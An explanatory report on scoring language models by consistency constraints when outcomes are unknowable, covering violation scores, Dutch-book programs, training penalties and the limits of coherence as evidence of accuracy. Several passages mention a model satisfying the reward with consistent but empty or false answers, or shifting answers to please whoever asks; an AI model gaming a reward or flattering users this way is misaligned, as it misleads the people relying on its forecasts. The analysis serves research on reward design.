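# Structural constraints as reward signals where outcomes are unknowable in advance

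## What are structural constraints, and why use them when outcomes cannot be checked?

A structural constraint is a relation that correct answers to linked questions must satisfy, whatever the answers turn out to be. Suppose someone asks a language model about the same event in two conversations on the same day, and it gives a 30% chance that the event happens by 2040 and a 20% chance that it happens by 2060. An event that happens by 2040 has also happened by 2060, so the 2060 probability must be at least as high as the 2040 one. We can detect this error without waiting for either date, but we can't tell from the two figures alone which is wrong. Changing both to 25% would remove the contradiction without adding any knowledge of the event.

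A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. Training changes those numbers so that the outputs improve by some measure. Often the measure is a reward, a number that the developers compute for each output, and training makes high-reward outputs more likely. In oversight, people or other programs examine a model's outputs and decide whether to rely on them. Training and oversight both normally use outcome labels, the observed results used to score answers.

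The usual score for forecasts is the Brier score, the mean squared gap between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A 30% forecast scores 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it does not. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25, which *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) treats as the score for random guessing. The Brier score also rewards honesty, because someone who believes the probability is p and states q expects a score of p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is smallest only when q equals p.

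Unlike the Brier score, a violation score can be computed without knowing the outcome. It is zero when the answers satisfy a constraint and increases the more they violate it. In the opening example, it could be the ten points by which the 2040 figure exceeds the 2060 figure. A model can lower its violation score by giving better answers, but also by giving answers that are consistent with one another yet empty or false. The method's usefulness depends on how easily a model can do the latter.

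### Four families of constraint

The opening case is an entailment constraint, which requires that P(A) ≤ P(B) whenever A implies B. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives another example. A model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage.

A monotonicity constraint allows the answer to move in only one direction as an input increases. For example, a forecast of the men's 100-metre world record can fall or stay level from one year to the next, but it cannot rise. Similarly, if everything else stays fixed, raising the income ceiling for a benefit cannot reduce the number of eligible households. The families of constraints overlap, so the opening case also becomes monotonic when it is given a series of deadlines (2040, 2050, 2060).

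A symmetry is a change to a question that should leave the answer the same or alter it in a known way. If you swap the two sides' pieces on a chessboard, mirror the board and give the move to the other player, the position is worth as much to the player now on move as it was to the player on move before. If you rotate the whole set-up of an airflow simulation by 90 degrees, the speeds should stay the same while the directions of flow turn by 90 degrees. Mathematicians call this invariance when the answer stays the same and equivariance when it changes in a way that matches the change to the question.

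Conservation means that parts sum to a fixed total. For example, the mass entering a system must equal the mass leaving it plus the mass that builds up inside. Probabilities must add up in the same way. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked models how likely a stock's next-day return was to land in various ranges, measured in standard deviations. In one case, a model gave 0.4000 to the range from −1 to 0 and 0.3833 to the range from 0 to 1, which sum to 0.7833, but it gave 0.8167 to the two ranges together. Stated probabilities are coherent if at least one probability distribution over the possible outcomes fits them, and none fits these three.

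Some useful constraints rest on assumptions as well as logic. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024), a study of forecasts that experts and generalists made in 1988 and 1997, gives the example of a 1% chance of nuclear war in each year. If the years are independent, the chance of at least one war in a century is 1 − (1 − 0.01)¹⁰⁰, or 63.4%. People who average the yearly figures answer 1%, and people who add them answer 100%. Logic alone permits both answers, though they look absurd. 1% would be right if war in any one year meant war in all of them, and 100% would be right if exactly one war were certain and only its year unknown. A check that flags these answers relies on independence, or something near it, and is only as sound as that assumption.

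### Why the outcome is missing

Some outcomes have not happened yet. The 25-year forecasts that Tetlock and colleagues collected in 1997 could not be scored until 2022, and a few 100-year forecasts cannot be scored until 2097.

Other outcomes can never be observed. When a government rejects a policy, no one sees what that policy would have done. Fluri and colleagues mention a legal example, in which a judge jails a suspect and nobody can find out whether the suspect would have reoffended on release. Experiments can sometimes estimate an average effect across many cases, but they cannot show what would have happened in a particular case had the decision been different.

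Overseers can also see some outcomes that they are unable to judge. Hardly anyone can tell whether a chess engine's twenty-third move was the best one available, even after seeing the engine win the game, because it plays better than any person who might grade it. The right answer exists and may even be computable in principle, but the overseer lacks the skill or the computing time to find it.

### Waiting, past questions and human raters

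The most reliable way to check a future outcome is to wait for it, but that is much too slow for training. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) points out that a proper study of forecasts ten or more years ahead takes at least ten years. Muehlhauser looked at old forecasts instead and found that many were too vague to score. One from 1964 predicted "reliable" weather forecasts between 1972 and 1988 but didn't define "reliable". Precise forecasts could also be hard to check. Researchers had to guess whether a 1980 prediction that 400 cities would pass a million inhabitants by 2000 had come true, because their sources had no figures for exactly that year.

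In a 2022 forecasting tournament, accuracy on near-term questions has so far given little help in deciding whose long-term estimates to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 169 experts and practised forecasters answered questions about threats to humanity, and that 38 of the tournament's 172 questions have resolved. Participants' accuracy on those 38 showed almost no correlation with how large they thought the long-term risks were. This does not show that short-term skill is useless at long range.

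Testing on past questions is quicker. In a backtest, researchers ask a model about events that have already resolved, as though from an earlier date, and score it at once. But information from after that date can leak into the test and reveal the answers. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) compare this to a visit from a time traveller. If someone from 2035 asks whether humans will find alien life before 2040, the answer must be yes, since otherwise the traveller could not yet grade the reply. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published test set, and at least 10% in another, revealed their answers in much the same way. Search tools also leak later information. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 showed the Wuhan Institute of Virology prominently, probably partly because of later events.

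The standard check for leakage is to compare a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff, the date at which its training text ends. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) tried this on five leading models, using only questions that resolved after the cutoffs, so the models could not have remembered the answers. Four of the five still looked contaminated. Models know more about the period near their cutoff than about later times, and the resulting drop in scores looks just like leakage. The paper also proves that no number of forecasts and outcomes is enough to tell the two apart without outside information.

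In Zhang and Stadie's model of leakage, even a partial memory of the outcome can distort a backtest. A forecast that memory pulls halfway towards the true outcome keeps half its error. Because the Brier score squares the error, this removes 75% of the penalty, where a complete memory would remove all of it. Backtests can still be useful, because one sound reference, such as a comparable model that cannot have seen the outcomes, is enough to correct the score. But even a corrected backtest cannot evaluate a policy that nobody tried, and a new type of event may have no suitable past cases.

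The remaining option is human judgement. People can rate an answer without knowing the outcome, and developers already use such ratings widely in training. But a rater who cannot tell a good forecast for 2060 from a bad one will have to judge mostly by how convincing it sounds. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) proposes a more disciplined method, reciprocal scoring, which tests forecasters on how well they predict other forecasters' judgements. This gives a score immediately, but it does not penalise errors that all the forecasters share.

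A consistency check is a set of linked questions together with the constraint their answers must meet. It can be scored as soon as the model answers. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues built 3,000 of these checks around questions that resolve in 2028, and anyone can compute the violation scores now. However, the checks do not measure whether the answers match the outcomes.

### Four uses of a constraint

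When a model breaks a constraint, as with the 30% and 20% forecasts, the mildest response is to evaluate it, which means recording the violation, warning whoever relies on the forecasts, and leaving the model unchanged. Andrews and Sarkar did this for fifteen models.

One can also repair the answers afterwards. Projection moves inconsistent answers to the nearest consistent ones, which here means 25% for both dates using squared distance. Paleka and colleagues built a more elaborate repair tool, ArbitrageForecaster, which asks a model further related questions and adjusts its answers to make them more consistent with one another. These repairs don't change the model itself, so it will keep producing inconsistent answers.

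During training, the developer subtracts the violation score from the reward over many thousands of linked questions, hoping the model will also stop contradicting itself on questions outside the training set.

Finally, a designer can build the constraint into the model so that it cannot be violated. The model would have to produce three probabilities that sum to one, instead of two separate ones, for these outcomes: the event happens by 2040, it happens between 2041 and 2060, or it does not happen by 2060. The probability that it happens by 2060 is then the sum of the first two, so it cannot be lower than the probability for 2040. This works well when the designer knows in advance which questions are related. It is much harder for a chatbot that takes free-text questions from different users in conversations that share no memory.

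These uses also differ in how much evidence a satisfied constraint provides about a model's accuracy. If a model satisfies a constraint without having been adjusted to do so, that is at least some evidence. The evidence is much weaker after repair, training or redesign, because the developer has arranged for the constraint to be satisfied.

### Older work on the same problem

Software engineers faced this problem decades ago. In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) considered programs whose correct output no one has a practical way of knowing. Their example is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a large network. Checking a single answer is impractical, but the return journey must have the same length (a symmetry), and if the route passes through an intermediate point, the shortest distances to and from that point must add up to the total (a conservation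 rule). They wrote a short program with a deliberate mistake, and these checks exposed it without anyone knowing the true distance. Fluri and colleagues describe their own checks on AI models as an instance of this method. The method can miss errors, since a program that returned a distance of zero for every pair of points would pass both tests.

The use of constraints in training is slightly older still. Abu-Mostafa (1992), in *A Method for Learning from Hints*, proposed teaching neural networks with "hints", which are known properties of the function to be learned. Each hint becomes a source of training errors. For invariance, the error is (g(x) − g(x′))², where g is the network's current guess and x and x′ are two inputs that should get the same answer. For monotonicity, the error is the same square if the two answers are in the wrong order and zero otherwise, so the error in the opening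 case would be (0.30 − 0.20)², or 0.01. Abu-Mostafa treated ordinary labelled examples as one more hint and minimised a weighted sum of all the errors. He granted that building a hint into the model gives its full benefit wherever that is feasible. Later work applied the method to noisy foreign-exchange markets, in Abu-Mostafa's review *Hints* (1995), and to credit card applications and medical diagnosis, in Sill and Abu-Mostafa's *Monotonicity Hints* (1996). Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make the corresponding case for language models. They argue that developers mostly score each answer on its own and that some failures can't be seen that way. A model that shifts its answer to suit the opinion of whoever is asking may sound reasonable in every conversation, and the shift is visible only when conversations are compared. They propose scoring groups of answers by how well they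 fit together.

One objection is that specifying the right relations may be as hard as specifying the right answers. Pres and colleagues reply that it is usually easier to see whether two answers agree than to produce a correct one, and that language models can do much of this judging. The reply is convincing for probabilities, where the check is arithmetic, but weaker where a second model has to decide whether two paragraphs mean the same thing, since that model's mistakes then enter the reward. Pres and colleagues also concede that a model might learn to avoid contradiction by becoming too cautious to commit to any claim, so they want consistency training either to run alongside ordinary training for helpfulness and specificity, or to start from a finished model with a penalty for drifting too far from it. Abu-Mostafa described the underlying worry more generally in 1992, when he wrote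 that the quality of a hint depends on how reliably a small error on the hint predicts a small error on the function.

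## How is a broken constraint turned into a reward?

A developer turns a broken constraint into a reward in five steps. They write a set of linked questions, ask the model each one separately, check whether the answers satisfy the constraint, compute a violation score, and use the score to adjust the model. Most of the mathematics is in the scoring, but a mistake in an earlier step can make training penalise correct answers.

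### Writing the questions and asking them

Paleka and colleagues define a consistency check as a pair of relations, R between questions and S between answers, such that

R(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ S(F(x₁), …, F(xₙ)).

Here x₁ to xₙ are questions and F(x) is the probability the forecaster gives x. If R is "x₂ is the negation of x₁", then S is "the two probabilities sum to 1".

Their base questions came from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, from news articles, and from a language model, which also combined the questions into linked sets. Pairing questions at random produces odd ones, such as whether SpaceX will be worth $200 billion by 2030, given that Sri Lanka's rice production grows 40% by 2040. A model therefore rated 2,000 candidate combinations for relevance, and the researchers kept the 200 highest-rated for each check.

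Another model call rejected sets whose questions did not have the intended relation, which is easy to get wrong. For example, one question in the paper has a title about people landing on Mars "before 2030", but its detailed criteria accept a landing up to 31 December 2030. If someone wrote the negation from the title alone, a landing in mid-2030 would make both questions resolve to yes. Accurate probabilities could then add up to more than 1, and training would penalize a model for giving them.

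Andrews and Sarkar avoid this problem by defining events numerically. They divide a stock's next-day return into four ranges, which can be combined into 14 events (excluding the impossible event and the certain one), so arithmetic determines how the events are related.

They also put each question to the model in a fresh session, as if different users had asked. When they put all 14 questions in one query, their main test model produced almost no contradictions, so a developer who asked everything together would have little to penalise. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, suggests giving the model the same role throughout a batch, such as weather forecaster, because it is unclear whether answers given in different roles should agree.

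Recording the answers can go wrong too. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, took probabilities from how likely the model was to begin its reply with each answer. In one format, a Cyrillic letter that labelled an option was also the first letter of the Russian word for "true". This inverted the recorded answers, and Dragonevskiy had to discard the run.

### The ten checks

Paleka and colleagues use ten checks. In the table, A, B and C are events and P is the probability that the model states.

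| Check | What the model is asked about | Condition on the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | A; not A | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 |
| Paraphrase | A; B, which means the same | P(A) = P(B) |
| Consequence | A; B, which A implies | P(A) ≤ P(B) |
| AndOr | A; B; A and B; A or B | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) |
| And | A; B; A and B | max(P(A) + P(B) − 1, 0) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B)) |
| Or | A; B; A or B | max(P(A), P(B)) ≤ P(A or B) ≤ min(1, P(A) + P(B)) |
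| But | A; B but not A; A or B | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) |
| Cond | A; B given A; A and B | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) |
| CondCond | A; B given A; C given A and B; A and B and C | P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(A and B and C) |
| ExpEvidence | A; B; A given B; A given not B | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × (1 − P(B)) |

The inequalities allow a wider range of answers than the equations. If a model gives A a 60% chance and B a 70% chance, the And check accepts anything from 30% to 60% for both happening. ExpEvidence is an equation, so it accepts only one value. For example, a model that puts the chance of a recession at 30% if interest rates rise and 10% if they don't, and gives a rise a 50% chance, must put the overall chance of a recession at 20%.

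### Scoring by arbitrage

The obvious score for a Negation check is the gap |p + q − 1|, where p is the probability given for the event and q the probability given for its negation. The pairs (0.5, 0.6) and (0.89, 0.01) both score 0.1, so they count as equally bad. In the first pair, the answers imply a 50% and a 40% chance that the event happens. In the second, they imply an 11% and a 1% chance that it doesn't, so the fair price of insurance against the event not happening differs by a factor of eleven.

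Paleka and colleagues therefore measure how much money a bettor could extract from a bookmaker whose prices are inconsistent. Their bookmaker is a logarithmic market maker, which moves its prices as people bet. If the prices never changed, a bettor could repeat the same bets forever, and even the smallest contradiction would yield unlimited profit. Someone who moves the price of an event from p₀ to p₁ gains log p₁ − log p₀ if the event happens and log(1 − p₁) − log(1 − p₀) if it does not, using natural logarithms. Either figure can be negative.

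For Negation, suppose the bettor moves the price of the event from p to r, and the price of its negation from q to 1 − r. The total profit is

- 2 log r − log[p(1 − q)] if the event happens,
- 2 log(1 − r) − log[(1 − p)q] if it does not.

The bettor can count only on the smaller of the two. Raising r increases the first and reduces the second, so the guaranteed profit is largest where they are equal. Solving for r gives

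r = √(p(1 − q)) / [√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)],

and putting this value back into either line gives the violation score:

V(p, q) = −2 log[√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)].

For answers of 0.5 and 0.6, r is about 0.4495 and V is about 0.0102. If the event happens, the bettor loses 0.1065 on the first question and gains 0.1166 on the second. If it doesn't, the bettor gains 0.0962 on the first and loses 0.0861 on the second. The bettor profits by about 0.01 either way. For answers of 0.89 and 0.01, V is 0.057, more than five times as much.

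The score also penalizes small errors only lightly, which is useful because a model's answers often vary slightly from one run to the next. Answers of 0.5 and 0.6 score about 0.01, while answers of 0.5 and 0.51, with a tenth of the gap, score only about 0.0001. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed once the score reaches 0.01, which corresponds roughly to giving the Republicans and the Democrats a combined 110% chance of winning a presidential election. A model that is certain of both an event and its negation gets an infinite score, so a developer who trains on this measure has to cap the score or keep answers away from 0 and 1.

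The same method gives −2 log[√(pq) + √((1 − p)(1 − q))] for Paraphrase, where p and q are the two answers. Cond also uses this formula, with P(A) × P(B given A) in place of p and P(A and B) in place of q. A broken Consequence check is scored the same way as Paraphrase, so the report's opening pair, 30% by 2040 and 20% by 2060, scores about 0.0135 and fails. For most of the other checks, the algebra gets messy, so the researchers compute the score numerically. The scores can be added because every check yields a profit in the same unit.

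The alternative, the frequentist metric, involves no bettor and tests whether sampling noise could explain the gap. For Negation it divides |p + q − 1| by √(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) + 0.001). The pairs (0.5, 0.6) and (0.89, 0.01) both have a gap of 0.1, but the first scores 0.14 and the second 0.30, because random error should be smaller near 0 and 1. The added 0.001 keeps the score finite when the model is certain.

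### The Dutch-book linear program

A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes a profit whatever happens. Andrews and Sarkar keep the bookmaker's prices fixed and make the profit finite by limiting the bettor to one unit of total stakes. They list every outcome that the questions can distinguish. Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 otherwise, pᵢ is the model's probability for event i, and bᵢ is the amount staked on it, which is negative for a bet against. The violation score is

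ℓ(p) = max over b of [min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ)], subject to Σᵢ|bᵢ| ≤ 1.

The bettor chooses the stakes that maximize profit in the worst outcome. This is a linear program, which standard software can solve exactly. By a theorem of de Finetti, the maximum is zero if and only if the probabilities are coherent.

In Andrews and Sarkar's example from the previous section, the figures are 0.4000 and 0.3833 for two neighbouring ranges and 0.8167 for the two combined. The bettor buys a third of a unit of each range and sells a third of a unit of the combined range. The purchases cost 0.7833/3, or 0.2611, and the sale brings in 0.8167/3, or 0.2722. If the return lands in either range, the bettor collects a third of a unit on one purchase and pays out a third of a unit on the sale. If it lands elsewhere, nobody pays anything. The bettor keeps the difference of 0.0111 in every case.

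This profit is also the distance from the model's answers to the nearest coherent ones, where distance means the largest change to any single answer. The proof treats the bet as a game between the bettor and an opponent who chooses the outcome:

1. Letting the opponent choose a probability distribution π over outcomes, instead of a single outcome, changes nothing. The bettor's expected profit is an average over outcomes, and an average cannot be lower than its lowest member.
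2. The minimax theorem applies to games of this kind. The bettor can guarantee the same profit whether the opponent commits to π before or after the bets.
3. Suppose the opponent commits first. The bettor's best reply is to stake the whole unit on the event where the model's probability differs most from the probability under π, and the expected profit is the size of that difference.
4. The opponent therefore picks the π that makes the largest difference as small as possible. That smallest value is the distance to the coherent set.

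In the example, the three answers miss by 0.0334 in total. The smallest repair raises the answer for each separate range by 0.0111 and lowers the answer for the combined range by 0.0111, giving 0.4111, 0.3944 and 0.8056 (which add up, apart from rounding). Any other repair changes at least one answer by more. Scores of this kind are older than language models. *Measuring Inconsistency in Probabilistic Knowledge Bases* (2012) measured inconsistency by the smallest change to the stated values that makes them consistent.

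For a Negation pair, the linear program gives |p + q − 1|/2, as Dragonevskiy notes. That is 0.05 for both (0.5, 0.6) and (0.89, 0.01), and giving such different pairs the same score is the weakness that led Paleka and colleagues to adopt logarithms. The program's advantage is that it tests everything the answers jointly imply. Suppose a model gives each of three candidates a 40% chance of winning an election that only one of them can win. A developer who tested only pairs would miss the error, because any two of these figures are compatible. But the three add up to 120%, so a bettor who stakes a third of a unit against each candidate is sure of a profit of 0.067 units.

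This method has two drawbacks for training. When Andrews and Sarkar scored two stocks' separate sets of events together, the result was the larger of the two scores. A model would therefore get no credit for fixing the smaller contradiction, whereas adding up the scores of separate checks would reward both repairs. The program also takes much more computation as questions are added, because each unrelated question multiplies the number of outcomes. Four ranges on each of four days already give 256. Dragonevskiy addresses this by letting the bettor combine only a few linked questions at a time, which is quick to compute but can miss contradictions that appear only in larger sets.

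### Three ways to train on the score

Pres and colleagues describe three ways to use a consistency requirement in training. Let θ be the model's adjustable numbers, L(θ) its performance on its ordinary training objective, and V the violation score. All three methods keep L to guard against trivial answers.

With a **hard constraint**, training maximises L(θ) over only the models whose expected V is zero. Ordinary training adjusts the model in small steps and cannot easily enforce an all-or-nothing condition, so in practice developers enforce the constraint when the model answers, by discarding inconsistent answers and sampling again. As with constraints built into the model, the system has to know which questions belong together. It must also have all the answers to those questions before it releases any.

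With a **weighted penalty**, the developer maximises L(θ) − λ × (expected V), where λ sets how much consistency counts relative to everything else. Dragonevskiy trained a small model this way with λ = 1. A later version used λ = 0.3 in its main runs and added a Brier score on statements of known truth. Because Dragonevskiy took the probabilities directly from the model's internal likelihoods, ordinary calculus is enough to work out how each adjustable number affects the penalty. This calculation isn't possible if a model reasons in words and then writes "60%". The developer then needs reinforcement learning, which samples answers, scores them and makes the better ones more likely. Andrews considers the Dutch-book score suitable as a supporting term of this kind, but not as an objective on its own.

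The developer chooses λ by judging how much accuracy to give up for agreement, because the constraint does not determine it. λ multiplies the violation score, so making the score ten times larger has the same effect as making λ ten times larger. A λ that works for the arbitrage metric therefore does not suit the linear program, which gives a score of 0.05 where the arbitrage metric gives 0.01.

**Posterior regularisation** finds the consistent distribution of answers closest to what the model already produces, then moves the model towards it. It maximises L(θ) − min KL(q ‖ p_θ), where p_θ is the model's distribution over sets of answers, q ranges over the distributions that satisfy the constraint, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. The usual approximation is to sample sets of answers, keep the consistent ones and train the model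 to imitate them.

Suppose the model is asked twice about each date and gives 30% and 15% for 2040, and 20% and 35% for 2060. Of the four possible pairs, only 30% for 2040 with 20% for 2060 breaks the constraint. In the other three pairs, the 2040 answer is 15% twice and 30% once, and the 2060 answer is 35% twice and 20% once. Training the model to imitate these pairs lowers its typical answer for 2040 and raises its typical answer for 2060.

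### Dividing the reward among the answers

A violation score applies to a whole set of answers, but training has to change how the model produces each one. The simplest method is to give every answer in the set the same reward. *Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of training for several answers to a single question. The developer subtracts an average score from the set's score to get the advantage. Training then makes every answer in the set more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. *CASI* (2026), a paper on models that issue several searches at once, points out that sharing one reward correctly improves the set's expected score but does not determine how much each member contributed.

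Using many samples partly shows which answers are responsible for a broken constraint. Orney and colleagues reuse each answer in several sets and give it the average advantage of those sets. The same method can be applied to linked questions. In the 2040 and 2060 example, suppose the reward is minus the gap between two answers that are in the wrong order. The pair of 30% and 20% gets −0.10, the other three pairs get 0, and the average is −0.025. The advantages are then −0.075 for the bad pair and +0.025 for each of the others. The 30% and 20% answers each average −0.025, while 15% and 35% each average +0.025, so training favours the answers that fit best with the model's other answers.

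However, the answer that best fits the constraint need not be the most accurate. For example, a model asked four times whether an event will happen might answer 90% three times and 30% once, and always answer 10% when asked whether it will not happen. The 30% answer is inconsistent with every answer to the negated question, so it receives the whole penalty. If it came from the only attempt in which the model noticed a decisive fact, training would make the model less likely to notice that fact.

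*CASI* divides credit more carefully, using the Shapley value from game theory, which averages what each search adds over all the orders in which the searches could be combined. It scores different subsets of the searches while holding the retrieved material fixed. With the evaluator used in training, this method came closer than the others tested to a reference division of credit, but with a second evaluator it did no better than judging each search on its own.

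When a single constraint is broken, the Shapley value often splits the blame equally among the answers, whichever one is wrong. For example, any two of the answers 0.4000, 0.3833 and 0.8167 are compatible, and the contradiction appears only when all three are present, so each gets a third of the blame. The two answers in any Negation pair also share the blame equally, because one answer alone cannot contradict anything.

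Asking more linked questions can help identify which answer is wrong. Suppose the model also gives 0.2167 to a return outside both ranges. This is consistent with 0.4000 and 0.3833, since the three sum to 1, but not with 0.8167. Changing only 0.8167, to 0.7833, would make all four answers consistent, whereas keeping it would require changing at least two others. That is a reason to suspect 0.8167, but a weak one if the other answers share a mistake, as they easily might when they all come from the same model.

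The choice of violation score also affects how much each answer is changed. If the answers are (0.89, 0.01), projection by squared distance moves the event's probability to 94%, halfway between the 89% stated directly and the 99% implied by the other answer. The arbitrage metric moves it to 96.6%, because logarithms give more weight to the answer nearer certainty. Neither calculation uses any evidence about the event. A developer who expects the model to be overconfident has reason to distrust the arbitrage repair.

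Pres and colleagues also describe holding one answer fixed during each update and training the other to agree with it, alternating which one is fixed. If the 2060 answer stays at 20%, the 2040 answer has to fall from 30% to 20% or below. If the 2040 answer stays at 30%, the 2060 answer has to rise to at least 30%. Both changes bring the violation score to zero, so the developer needs an anchor to choose between them, such as outcome labels showing that the model's short-range forecasts are usually better.

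## What does consistency guarantee about accuracy?

If a model's violation score is zero, its probabilities could all be right together, but they may still be far from right. A theorem by the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti makes the first point exact, and its geometry explains the second.

### Coherent forecasts as averages of possible worlds

A possible world is a combination of outcomes that could occur for a list of events, written with 1 for each event that happens and 0 for each that does not. In the opening example, where the two events are "it happens by 2040" and "it happens by 2060", there are three possible worlds: (1, 1) if it happens by 2040, (0, 1) if it happens between 2041 and 2060, and (0, 0) if it does not happen by 2060. (1, 0) is impossible.

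De Finetti's theorem states that a forecast is coherent if and only if it is a weighted average of the possible worlds, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1. The coherent forecasts in the example therefore fill a triangle whose corners are the three worlds, and the forecast of 30% and 20% lies outside it. This holds because a probability distribution gives each world a weight, and the probability of an event is the total weight of the worlds in which it happens. That total is the weighted average of the event's 1s and 0s. Conversely, any such set of weights is a probability distribution over the worlds.

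A forecast that puts all its probability on one possible world is coherent, even if that world is false. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that all stock prices will rise by exactly 150%, and who is perfectly coherent but badly wrong. Their four-day stock questions distinguish 256 possible worlds, so there are 256 ways to answer with complete certainty and no contradiction, and 255 of them are false.

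Andrews points out that de Finetti's theorem works in both directions, so answers that pass the full test will also pass any other coherence test on the same data. A cleverer consistency test therefore would not help identify the true world among the 256. That requires something other than the constraints.

### A repair that improves the score whatever happens

Consistency does guarantee something about accuracy when the answers start out inconsistent. De Finetti defined coherence in two ways, which *Dominating countably many forecasts* (2014) sets side by side. Under one definition, no set of bets against the forecaster is sure to win. Under the other, no rival forecast is sure to get a better Brier score. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved the second connection for every continuous scoring rule that, like the Brier score,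 rewards people for stating what they believe. Their theorem has two parts:

- If a forecast is incoherent, some coherent forecast scores strictly better in every possible world.
- If a forecast is coherent, every different forecast scores worse in at least one possible world.

Suppose a model gives 0.6 to A and 0.6 to not-A. If A happens, the summed squared error is (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. If A does not happen, the two terms swap and the sum is the same. Changing both probabilities to 0.5 makes the sum 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 in either case, so the correction reduces the error by 0.02 and doesn't require knowing whether A will happen.

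The reason is geometric. Summed squared error is the squared distance between the forecast and the world that turns out to be real. The coherent forecasts form a shape with no dents, and all the worlds belong to it. Moving an outside point to the nearest point of such a shape brings it closer to everything in the shape at once. Predd and colleagues use the inequality

|w − g|² ≤ |w − f|² − |g − f|²,

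where f is the original forecast, g is its projection and w is any possible world. The saving is therefore at least the squared distance that the forecast moves. In the example each answer moves by 0.1, which gives 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02.

In the opening example, replacing 30% and 20% with 25% for both dates reduces the total squared error by 0.005 if the event happens by 2040 or does not happen by 2060, and by 0.105 if it happens in between. The reduction is larger in between because both answers move towards the truth, while in the other two cases one moves towards it and the other moves away.

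The improvement that projection guarantees depends on the square of the distance the answers move, so it is small when the contradictions are small. If a set of answers yields an arbitrage profit of d on Andrews and Sarkar's measure, the answers can be made coherent by moving each by at most d, so the guaranteed improvement in the Brier score is at most d². Among the fifteen models tested, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest average profit, 0.0021, and Mistral Small 3.2 had the highest, 0.1994. For sets of answers with those profits, the guaranteed improvements are at most about 0.000004 and 0.04 respectively. All fifteen models had Brier scores of about 0.2, so the guaranteed improvement is a tiny fraction of the most coherent model's error.

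The repair also has to match the scoring rule. Given probabilities of 0.89 for an event and 0.01 for its negation, the arbitrage metric's repair puts the event at 96.6%. This is sure to improve a logarithmic score, but if the event does not happen, it worsens the Brier score, raising the summed squared error from 1.772 to 1.866. Under some scoring rules, no repair is guaranteed to improve the score. If the penalty is the absolute difference between probability and outcome, then 0.6 and 0.6 give a total penalty of 1.0 whether or not the event happens, and so do 0.5 and 0.5.

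### Why training does not inherit the guarantee

The theorem guarantees that *some* coherent forecast is better in every world, but not that every coherent forecast is. The pair 0.1 for A and 0.9 for not-A has a violation score of zero, yet its squared error is 0.81 + 0.81 = 1.62 if A happens, about three times that of the contradictory answers 0.6 and 0.6. A coherent pair beats 0.6 and 0.6 in both worlds only if it puts A between about 49% and 51%.

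Projection selects a point in that narrow band by construction, whereas a training penalty only requires the model to reach some point in the coherent set. If training could adjust the two answers directly, this difference would hardly matter, because the penalty (p + q − 1)² is equally sensitive to both answers, and small steps that reduce it would lower both from 0.6 to 0.5. But training adjusts the model's parameters, and one answer may respond far more than the other. If only the answer for not-A moves, the model ends at 0.6 for A and 0.4 for not-A. Its total squared error, originally 0.52 either way, then falls to 0.32 if A happens but rises to 0.72 if A does not happen.

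Once a model's answers are coherent, the violation score no longer affects training. Suppose the available information supports an 80% chance of A. A model that answers 80% for A and 20% for not-A has an expected summed squared error of 0.32, and one that answers 10% and 90% has an expected error of 1.30, but both receive the same consistency reward. Any pressure toward the more accurate forecast therefore has to come from an anchor, such as outcome labels, or from what the model had already learned.

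A developer can recover part of the guarantee by projecting the answers first and then training the model to reproduce the projected versions, which are sure to score better than the originals. The guarantee does not cover targets that the model learns imperfectly, or its answers to other questions, which training will also change.

### The philosophical debate about coherence and truth

Philosophers have argued about a similar problem for much longer. Coherentism is the view that a belief is justified by fitting together with other beliefs. In this debate, "coherence" usually means that claims support one another, which is a stronger requirement than obeying the laws of probability. For example, the probabilities someone assigns to two unrelated claims can obey those laws even though neither claim supports the other.

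The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* describes two standard objections. The isolation objection is that agreement among beliefs is internal, so it is unclear why it should reveal anything about the outside world. The alternative-systems objection is that any coherent system of beliefs could have equally coherent alternatives that contradict it. De Finetti's geometry gives an exact version of the second objection, since each of the 256 worlds in the stock example is a complete and coherent set of answers that contradicts the other 255. Olsson's (2002) *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* notes that a well-composed novel may be more coherent than reality but is still usually untrue.

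The best-known reply comes from the philosopher C. I. Lewis, who in 1946 discussed unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Any one of them might be lying or mistaken. But there are many false stories they could have told, so they would be very unlikely to all tell the same one. The simplest explanation of their agreement is that the story is true.

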